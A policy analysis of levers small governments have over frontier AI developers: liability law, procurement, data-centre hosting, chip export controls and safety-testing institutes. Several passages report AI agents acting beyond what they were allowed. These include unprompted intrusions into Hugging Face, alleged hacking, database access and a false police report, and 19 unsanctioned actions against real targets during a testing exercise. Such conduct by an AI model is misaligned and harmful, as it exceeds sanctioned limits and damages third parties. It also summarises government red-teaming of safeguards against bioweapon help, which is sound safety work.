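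OpenAI said SB 3444 reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for serious harm to children (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). SB 3444's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, soon said that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is some evidence that liability worries developers, because a company has little reason to lobby against a threat it doesn't take seriously.

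### From chatbot deaths to catastrophic risk

Courts are well equipped to handle a case like Raine's. The victim is identifiable, the conversation is on record, and a large developer can afford the damages and add parental controls without changing how it trains models.

It would be much harder to hold a developer liable for a biological attack, because a criminal would have carried it out. OpenAI is already using that defence in a lawsuit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees, developers would probably use the same defence against victims of a terrorist who used a model. Even if the victims won, the developer might not have enough money to pay them.

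Loss of control fits liability law better. When an agent breaks into another company's systems unprompted, no criminal user shares the blame, and a developer would struggle to call the break-in protected speech. The attack on Hugging Face also closely resembled Weil's near misses, since it did limited damage but the same failure could have done far more. The incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses are common enough for his scheme to work, though they provide little evidence about biological weapons. But unless Hugging Face could prove malice or recklessness, it could recover little more than its own losses. Product liability would also be an awkward basis for a claim, because OpenAI hadn't yet released or sold one of the models involved.

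In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over such incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It relies on the same Californian consumer law as Bonta's lawsuit. Private parties can use that law only if they have lost money or property, so the groups will have to show that the incidents caused them such a loss. They are seeking a court order, not damages. If they win, the judge could order all five companies to change how they test their models, but none would have to pay for the risks it has already taken.

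## Can governments change developers' conduct through what they buy?

Those lawsuits can succeed only if a judge finds that a developer broke the law. A government that buys AI can write a safety condition into the contract without a court ruling or a new statute, and a developer that wants the sale has to accept it. California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools" governments have for shaping markets.

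### How much weight a buyer has

A developer that refuses a purchasing condition loses less than one that leaves a market, because it gives up only the government's orders and keeps its private customers. In the small country imagined earlier, a developer earns $60 million a year. If the government accounts for a tenth of that, refusing costs the developer $6 million in revenue and perhaps $3 million in profit. The developer would spend $5 million on safety documents to stay in the market, but not just to keep the government's business.

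In some cases, the buyer has more influence than this suggests. Government approval can help a developer sell to hospitals and banks, and a developer that doesn't meet the government's condition may lose the contract to a rival that already does.

The effect on safety also depends on whether a condition concerns the model or only the service that the government receives:

| Contract term | What the developer changes | Who is safer |
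|---|---|---|
| Keep government data out of training | The service | The buyer |
| Block certain requests from officials' accounts | The service | The buyer |
| Let an outsider test the model for help with weapons | How it tests the model | Potentially everyone |
| Protect the model's weights better against theft | Its own security | Everyone |

Governments mostly buy the same models as other customers. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) describes the tools state workers use as off-the-shelf software with limited customisation. Few buyers spend enough to justify changing the model itself.

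American courts also distinguish between buying and regulating. In 1986 the US Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from boycotting companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing their general conduct and Congress had already decided how to punish such violations. A state's conditions are therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if they apply to the model it is buying than if they apply to a developer's unreleased models.

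### What California's order covers

Newsom gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. A company would attest to its policies and safeguards, and explain them, on subjects including:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
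- models that show harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance

None of these is a catastrophic risk. The list isn't exhaustive, and the order also mentions "public safety", so officials could add weapons or loss of control without a new order. But Newsom's summary in September described the order as protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. That month he asked for changes to the law to address severe risks, and Governor of California took the same approach in November. Legislation suits these risks better, because a contract term can't reach a developer that sells nothing to the state.

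Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". The certifications "may be incorporated" into contracts, and the governor decides whether to adopt them. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that agencies don't have to re-examine existing contracts. The trade journal The Government Contractor (2026) nevertheless expects California's terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. This is plausible for the policies themselves, because a company can write one policy on illegal images and use it everywhere. Even so, the certifications would count only as level 1 influence.

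The departments don't appear to have published any certifications. *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in*, by the data company NationGraph, counts nine AI tenders in the 30 days to 27 August, about three times the usual rate, and attributes the increase to new certification standards. But it cites no document containing them, and the buyers it names are local bodies such as the San Diego police, which the March order doesn't cover. Newsom's September order lists guidelines and pilot projects that followed his 2023 order on AI, but no results from the March one. The departments may have sent him recommendations privately.

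California already has a purchasing process for everyday AI tools, set up under an earlier order. According to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, a state agency first assesses the risk of its intended use. If the risk is low, the agency keeps the assessment form on file and goes ahead. The agency must send moderate-risk and high-risk uses to the department for review.

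This is a sensible way to protect Californians from bad benefits decisions, but it does little about frontier risk. An agency's use of a frontier model to summarise documents is low-risk, even if the same model could help someone else make a weapon.

### R Street's criticism

R Street, a free-market think tank, accuses Newsom of abandoning the position he took when he vetoed SB 1047, that rules should depend on how people use a model. It argues that his purchasing order would treat a tool that summarises meetings like one that predicts crime. It also complains that the order leaves terms such as "harmful bias" undefined, sets no pass mark and offers rejected companies no appeal. In its view, officials would settle contested political questions that legislators should debate in public.

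R Street is right that definitions are missing, but the order called for recommendations, and the departments could still supply the definitions. Its complaint about context is weaker because the state already sorts purchases by use.

A vague certification could also fail because officials don't enforce it. Industry Insider — California reports that state officials told vendors an earlier form about generative AI would not disqualify anyone from a contract. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) found that the state had failed to report some high-risk systems it was using. A buyer that doesn't know which systems it has will struggle to check developers' claims about them. California has started to hire people who could help. An adviser on frontier AI safety joined the Department of Technology in July 2026 (Friedrich, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program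 on Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

### What happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic

The order's second section covers companies that the federal government labels supply chain risks, meaning suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. California's chief information security officer must review any new label. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

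The dispute clearly prompted the section, though it doesn't name Anthropic and the word "new" may exclude a label that the Pentagon had imposed four weeks earlier. The California governor's office criticises federal attempts to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what followed, drawing on the court's opinion:

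1. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.
3. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.
4. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

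The Pentagon usually applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It had designated Anthropic under two separate legal powers, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

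That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges were concerned with the model as well as the contract, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

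The Pentagon could do far more than cancel a contract, because its label also affects what its contractors buy. No state or small country has a comparable network of suppliers. Anthropic still gave up the Pentagon's business and kept its two restrictions. The money may not have mattered much, since by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending $200 million on computing and infrastructure about every two days. It also had a reputation for caution to protect.

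The US government achieved more as a regulator than as a buyer. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts.

The Pentagon was also asking for fewer restrictions. Governments can use their purchasing power to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, and the largest buyers may not want caution. A developer might have to promise California that it has safeguards against surveillance while promising the Pentagon that it can use the model for any lawful purpose. Different terms in each contract could resolve this conflict, but not if the restriction is built into a model that both customers use.

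In June, California arranged for state and local agencies to buy Claude from Anthropic at half price, with training and technical support (Maxwell, 2026, *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*). The federal label did not prohibit this, because it covered only defence work. The state didn't say what it expected to spend. Maxwell mentions no safety conditions, so if California had bargaining power, it seems to have used it to get a discount.

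R Street objects that a state security officer lacks the classified intelligence needed to second-guess a federal label. That would be a serious problem if the federal government suspected a company of spying, but it matters less in Anthropic's case, where the main disagreement was over publicly reported contract terms.

### What a smaller government could ask for

A small government's total purchasing budget overstates its influence over AI developers. Scottish public bodies spend about £16 billion a year on goods, services and building works, which is more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, but most of that money goes on things like roads, social care and medical supplies.

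Technology spending is a better guide. Singapore's government planned to spend about S$3.3 billion (US$2.5 billion) on information technology in the 2024 financial year. Suppose it spent 5% of that on OpenAI's products, which is probably an overestimate. That would be US$125 million, or about 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and a smaller share now that the company has grown. OpenAI would want to keep such a customer but wouldn't redesign a model for it.

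Existing rules also limit what these governments can ask:

- **Scotland** already uses purchasing for social aims. A 2014 law makes public bodies consider community benefits, such as training and jobs, in contracts worth £4 million or more. But conditions must relate to what the body is buying, so a Scottish hospital could ask how a developer had tested the model on offer, but probably not how it runs the rest of its business.
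- **Ontario** has had a directive on responsible AI use since December 2024. It makes ministries and provincial agencies manage the risks of the AI they use. As in New South Wales, the duty falls on the public body and not on the developer.
- **Singapore** could ask every bidder for results from its voluntary testing toolkits, which would make them compulsory for suppliers without a new law.

A small buyer's best option is probably to ask for information that a developer already has. For example, a contract could require the developer to tell the government within 72 hours if it loses control of a model that the government uses, even if no one is hurt. The government can write its own definition of an incident, so the contract can cover incidents that SB 53's definition leaves out. The clause would cost the developer little, and the government could cancel the contract or sue if the developer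 broke it.

### Would common terms give buyers more weight?

If ten governments each spent $125 million a year with one developer, they would provide $1.25 billion of its annual revenue. If half of that were profit, losing all ten would cost the developer $625 million a year. That is more than the $500 million cost of the model change that no small country in the earlier example could obtain alone.

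But the governments would all have to be willing to stop buying. A developer could offer one of them a large discount to drop the condition, and California's half-price deal suggests how tempting that would be. The governments would also need an acceptable alternative supplier, such as a rival developer that met the condition. If every developer refused, they would have to drop the condition or do without frontier models.

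Brookings makes the most detailed case for buying together, but its aim is to make countries less dependent on American and Chinese AI. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories, such as robotics and critical infrastructure, and let each other's companies compete for the contracts. Guaranteed orders would help these suppliers raise money and grow, as early orders helped Airbus. The plan contains no safety conditions for frontier developers.

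Brookings notes that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. As in Scotland, only a small part of this could go on AI. World Trade Organization rules on government purchasing also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so Brookings suggests relying on security exceptions. A safety condition should raise fewer problems under these rules because it can apply equally to American, Chinese and French developers.

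Governments could therefore use binding commitments without trying to build an industry. They could agree on one test report, like the standard summary Christoph proposed for the EU, and refuse to buy any frontier model that lacked it. Brookings warns that Gaia-X, a European data and cloud project, spent years on standards without producing a serious competitor to the American cloud companies, partly because no single body was responsible for a product. To avoid the same problem, a purchasing group would need someone with authority to reject a bad report and remove the model from every member's approved list.

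## Do places that host data centres or make chip equipment gain a say over safety?

Developers can do without most government customers, but they need electricity, land and chips, and some small governments control the supply of these. Governments that host data centres have used this control to bargain over power, water, jobs and investment. None appears to have required safety tests or protection of model weights as a condition of building a data centre.

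### What a host controls

AI developers use data centres for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, and for the largest models it uses tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users, which a developer can spread over many smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on inference.

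A host government decides whether a company may build a data centre and how much power and water the site can use. It usually doesn't know what the machines are doing. The owner is often a cloud company or landlord that rents the machines to a developer, and the developer can switch from inference to training without a new permit.

A 50-megawatt data centre could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about twelve weeks. This assumes about 36,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling and performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips would be faster. But the largest training runs need far more power. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, estimated in 2025 that a single run might draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, which few small hosts could supply.

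A site that only runs inference still needs good security, because the model's weights have to be on its machines and a thief needs only one copy.

### Safety conditions a host could set

A host could attach conditions to a building permit or a power contract:

| Condition | What the data centre's operator would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Record who rents large amounts of computing, and why | Customers can lie or divide work among providers |
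| Security of model weights | Meet a standard for preventing theft, including by staff | Protects only the copies kept at that site |
| Notice of very large training runs | Tell the host when a run passes a threshold | The developer can train somewhere else |
| Right to inspect | Let the host's experts check records and security | Few governments have such experts |

A place that hosts data centres could require notice of training runs without seeing a developer's code or data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), companies that rent out computing power can already tell training from inference and measure how much computing a job has used, mostly from information that isn't confidential.

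Identity checks on data-centre customers would miss developers that own their data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies might also have to monitor and record their own use of compute.

California's SB 1047 came close to requiring any operator of a large computing cluster to check its customers' identities, but not as a condition of hosting. President Biden's 2023 order on AI began creating record-keeping duties for cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Norway has required data centre operators to register and maintain adequate security since January 2025, and EU law also sets cybersecurity duties for data centres. The Norwegian and EU rules may incidentally protect model weights, but they don't require operators to find out who is training which models.

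The clearest attempt to link hosting to model safety is a national bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would stop data centre construction across the United States until Congress required the government to review AI products before release. S&P Global (2026) thought the bill was so broad and vague that it suggested "theatrics". No state or province appears to have adopted the idea.

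### What hosts asked for and what they got

| Host | What it wanted | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | A good price and benefits for the province | A competition for 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres every two years |
| Quebec | Economic, social and environmental benefits from projects of 5 MW or more | Ministers choose who gets power; in 2023 they gave 956 MW to 11 projects |
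| Ireland | A secure power supply and more renewable energy | New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand |
| Singapore | Energy efficiency and economic benefits | After a pause from 2019 to 2022, four operators won about 80 MW |
| Scotland (Lanarkshire) | Jobs and investment | Promises of 3,400 jobs and £8.2 billion of private investment |
| United Arab Emirates | Chips and access to advanced models | Looser US chip rules and a planned 5 GW campus, with OpenAI as a customer |
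| New York | Environmental standards, protection from higher bills and community investment | A pause while officials write the rules |
| Texas | Facts about power, water, tax breaks and ownership | An audit of 250 to 300 projects |

These governments had good reasons to concentrate on electricity. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin. The energy regulator's new terms, set in December 2025, also required new sites to cover 80% of their annual demand with additional Irish renewable power. A host short of electricity will probably use most of its bargaining power to get more.

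Hosts sometimes treat customers differently depending on what their computers are used for. In December 2022 British Columbia suspended new power connections for cryptocurrency miners, which affected 21 projects seeking 1,403 megawatts, and a court upheld the decision in 2024. This is a useful precedent for treating AI training differently from other computing. But the province was protecting its electricity supply, which is clearly within its authority, and a court might be less willing to accept a power contract that regulated how AI models are tested for biological weapons risks.

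Scottish councils face a similar limit. A planning condition must serve a planning purpose and relate to the development, so a council could restrict noise from a data centre's generators but probably couldn't tell a tenant how to test its models. The UK government, not a Scottish one, designated Lanarkshire an "AI growth zone" in January 2026.

New York's governor had powers over both data centres and model safety. Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026. In July she paused state environmental permits for new data centres able to use at least 50 megawatts, enough to train a frontier model by the calculation above. But the order concerns environmental standards, electricity bills and community investment, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. It exempts sites used mainly for research, manufacturing,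 medical care or education, and doesn't affect local permits. Hochul expected the pause to last about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

Texas went further, even though it had courted the industry. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit all proposed data centres before approving any more grid connections. By then companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* says the audit covers ownership. This was the closest Texas came to an identity check, but a site's owner may not be the company training models there.

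In September Abbott also ordered a pause on environmental permits, but it was incomplete. Two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state agency said it was complying and had suspended the construction permits the critics cited (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). By 18 November it was reviewing permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

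### Why local bans have delayed so little

American towns and counties have adopted more than 300 bans or pauses on data centres since 2023, most of them in 2026. Communities wanted time to reconsider their policies and negotiate benefits, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). Greenwood (2026) found in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that by 4 November voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls.

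The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects these bans to delay only three projects. Those projects account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That count excludes the Texas permit pause. SemiAnalysis found that many bans do not cover a project's site or the permits it needs, or do not fall within its timeline. Boise, for example, banned "mega data centers" in November when it had no applications for one.

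The bans could have more effect if they spread, because developers would have fewer places to build. Fifteen states have considered moratorium bills, according to the North Dakota Legislature. But the voters who support them mostly object to higher utility bills, water use and noise. A developer could satisfy these voters by paying for a power station and recycling its water, without changing its models.

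### Bargaining before and after construction

Before construction, a host's bargaining power depends on how much better its site is than the next-best one. Often the main difference is how long the project would take. The research company BNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026).

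If a host can connect a one-gigawatt data centre now and the next-best site would involve a delay like the one in Texas, the developer should accept conditions costing up to about $300 million. Identity checks and notice of large training runs would cost far less. But if a neighbouring government has an equally good site ready and sets no conditions, the developer has no financial reason to accept even cheap ones.

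The host's bargaining power grows after construction. Say the developer has spent $12 billion on buildings and power equipment, and $30 billion on chips. It could move the chips, but leaving would mean abandoning most of the $12 billion, so the host could now demand much more. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971, using mines and oilfields as examples, and called it the obsolescing bargain.

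Developers know this too. They can ask for long contracts that fix the terms, or avoid governments known for changing them. A host would do better to announce its safety conditions early and write them into the original permit. Data Center Watch (2026) found in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that American governments increasingly set rules before anyone proposes a project, though mostly on land, water and power.

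Unlike mining, the work of a data centre can also move elsewhere. A developer that dislikes a host's rules on training can train in another country and use the local site for inference. The host's stronger position after construction is therefore most useful for setting conditions tied to the building, such as the security of weights and a right to inspect.

### What shortages do to the balance

A shortage of electricity helps any host with some to spare. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that grid bottlenecks and similar problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres by 2030. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, so a developer in a hurry can't wait for a better offer. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that developers with early contracts for power and equipment were adding capacity quickly,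 while power remained a constraint for the industry.

A chip shortage shifts bargaining power from hosts to whoever supplies the chips or controls their export. A developer that can get only enough chips for two data centres doesn't need a third site, so hosts have to compete for the two.

The United Arab Emirates shows both effects. It used its money and energy supplies to persuade the United States to change its rules on chip exports, which Leicht calls the only semi-public feat of serious AI geopolitics by a middle power. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. That November, the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to an Emirati and a Saudi company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

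So the supplier set the security conditions and the hosts accepted them. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expected something like this if the great powers came to treat AI as a military resource, with countries gaining access by running hardened data centres and guarding model weights. A small host therefore has a better chance of getting stronger security for weights than of getting, say, a slower release. The US government has its own reasons to want the weights protected, and is unlikely to help a developer resist such a demand.

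### ASML and TSMC

Of all small countries, the Netherlands and Taiwan have the strongest claim to control something frontier AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Replacing either company would take longer than finding another site for a data centre, which a developer can do in months or years.

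The Dutch government has used this position repeatedly, through export licences:

- Since 2019 it has not allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, after pressure from the first Trump administration.
- From September 2023, following talks with the United States and Japan, it required licences for some older but still advanced machines.
- In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two more models.
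- In April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

Dutch ministers justified these controls mainly by the military uses of advanced chips. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers by limiting their supply of chips, but they set no requirements for how any developer tests its models. A Chinese company would have lost chips however cautious it was, and American companies would have been unaffected even if they had no safety framework.

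One reason is that American pressure prompted the controls, and Washington wanted to keep an advantage over China. Another is that export law is designed to stop goods reaching particular countries or military users. Taiwan's controls have similar aims. In 2025 Taiwan required its companies to get licences before exporting to the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC.

### Could export licences serve safety?

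The argument for using export controls to influence AI safety is that a single decision could affect every frontier developer, including those no safety law covers. EU law lets member states restrict exports of goods with military uses for reasons of public security, and a Dutch minister could argue that a model able to help with biological weapons threatens public security.

The Netherlands could keep selling machines to TSMC but license them on condition that the resulting AI chips went only to data centres with identity checks and secure weights. But ASML doesn't deal with developers, so TSMC would have to pass the condition to Nvidia, Nvidia to a cloud company, and the cloud company to its tenant. Dutch officials would find it hard to detect a breach at the end of that chain, and they could punish it only by withholding machines from TSMC, which might have done nothing wrong.

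The threat would also work slowly. Suppose TSMC had 200 of the machines and was buying 30 more a year. A year without deliveries would leave it with 200 machines instead of 230. It would still be making chips, and developers would keep the chips they already had. Refusing to service the existing machines would work faster, but it would disrupt the supply of chips for phones, computers and medical equipment.

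The United States could also retaliate by blocking the light source that ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines need, which comes from the company's Californian subsidiary. Taiwan is in an even weaker position because it relies on American support against China. The Dutch government is also unlikely to put ASML's sales at risk for AI safety. ASML is one of Europe's most valuable companies, and in 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around its headquarters because it feared the company would expand elsewhere.

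Even people who want middle powers to use such strengths have goals other than safety in mind. Chatham House calls ASML's dominance a geopolitical bargaining chip and recommends that countries with specialised industries use them to bargain for long-term access to advanced models or computing power.

The Netherlands might have a better chance with a smaller request. Washington has needed Dutch cooperation each time it wanted to restrict ASML's sales to China, so next time the Netherlands could ask for something in return, such as prompt notice of serious AI incidents or access for European evaluators to American models before release. Neither would interrupt the supply of chips. But the Dutch have their own security reasons for restricting these sales, so American officials may expect them to agree anyway.

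## What does a small government gain by funding safety research and testing?

The UK has had access to unreleased American models for several years without threatening anyone's chip supply, because it funds a team of testers whose help developers want. The Netherlands might have to bargain with export licences for the same access. If the UK's approach works, any government with good universities might be able to gain some influence by funding similar testing.

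Research funding changes a developer's conduct only if researchers create a test or safeguard that works, and developers either adopt it or are required to by a regulator. Developers then have to act on the results by fixing a model or delaying its release. Most publicly funded programmes outside the United States and China have so far produced tests and research, but little that developers have acted on.

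| Programme | Public funding | Access to frontier models | Furthest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Before release, if the developer agrees | Developers fixed safeguards after its tests |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024; C$50 million more promised in 2026 | OpenAI's safety protocols | Research projects and joint tests with other countries |
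| Singapore's institute | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts it | Mostly models already on the market | Free testing tools that no law requires developers to use |
| Mila and LawZero (Quebec) | Grants to Mila; LawZero relies mainly on private donors | No special access announced | A design for a safeguard |
| CalCompute (California) | None announced | Doesn't test models | A legal instruction to write a plan |

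### What the UK gets for £60 million a year

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute has more than a hundred technical staff. The funding in the table comes from the science and technology department (DSIT)'s plans, which run to 2029/30. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), the institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It also works with companies on fixes and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

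Its best-documented success came in 2025, when OpenAI let it attack the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and on GPT-5. The testers looked for ways to get help with biological weapons. In September, OpenAI said the testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to retraining of the systems that monitor for misuse.

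This is level 2 influence. The account comes from OpenAI, which gains from looking cooperative, but OpenAI also had to admit that its safeguards had failed, so the account is fairly credible. There seems to be no public case in which the institute's findings delayed a release.

In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other organisations such as METR and Epoch AI have adopted. A smaller government could produce something similar for far less than £60 million a year.

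Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models against real targets, all from one hacking exercise that it had run 122 times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of finding it, but a government that sets up a testing team without good security could cause the kind of incident it wants to prevent.

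### How the budgets compare with a developer's spending

The UK's £60 million (about $80 million) would cover about 18 hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The Canadian institute's original annual budget of C$10 million would cover about an hour and a half.

The comparison makes the institutes look weaker than they are, because finding a flaw in a model costs far less than training the model. A few skilled people with the right access can find a way around a safeguard that took a large team to build. The difference in spending matters more for hiring, since developers can pay the same people much more. It is also growing, as the UK plans to spend slightly less each year than it did in 2025/26 while developers release more models with more abilities to check.

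### Why developers agree to be tested

At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, several developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. The UK institute then struggled for months to get access to some of those models, and it still has no legal power to require access.

Most other governments are in the same position. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU's can act on its findings. The researchers say governments usually build capacity first and put off imposing obligations until later. If the UK institute found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, it could warn the developer, tell ministers or publish the result, but it couldn't stop the release.

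An institute therefore has to offer something in return:

- **Expertise that companies lack.** Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Private companies can't easily hire people who have it, or let them use it.
- **Free testing.** A developer would rather hear about a flaw from an institute before release than from criminals afterwards.
- **Credibility.** Customers and regulators have more reason to believe a safety report if a government team took part in the tests.

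Developers may need this help more as models improve. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need greater access to more sophisticated models if they are to help find problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

California could supply some of the legal force that the institutes lack. If a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model until it has fixed any serious weakness that outside testers report, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable. California's attorney general could then sue if the developer ignored a British institute's finding. But developers have little reason to make this promise unless someone asks them to.

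### How the UK lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners without first letting the UK institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The US government was at least partly responsible. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

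OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either American officials had finished with Astra first, or the companies had more choice than the official suggested. Nobody has published enough to show which. Anthropic's decision also came weeks after the institute's embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that the findings prompted it.

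By 12 October the White House had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls the change a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

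The UK's institute, the best-funded in the world, lost access to an important model, and the government needed weeks of diplomacy to restore it, even though the UK is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States. Singapore or Canada could lose access just as quickly and might find it harder to get back.

An American export rule can have the same effect. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June 2026 directive barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries. Working with several developers gives an institute a little protection, but not against a rule that covers all of them.

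### Canada's institute

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and has since renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. One part of the institute's programme funds projects that academics propose, and the other funds projects that the government chooses.

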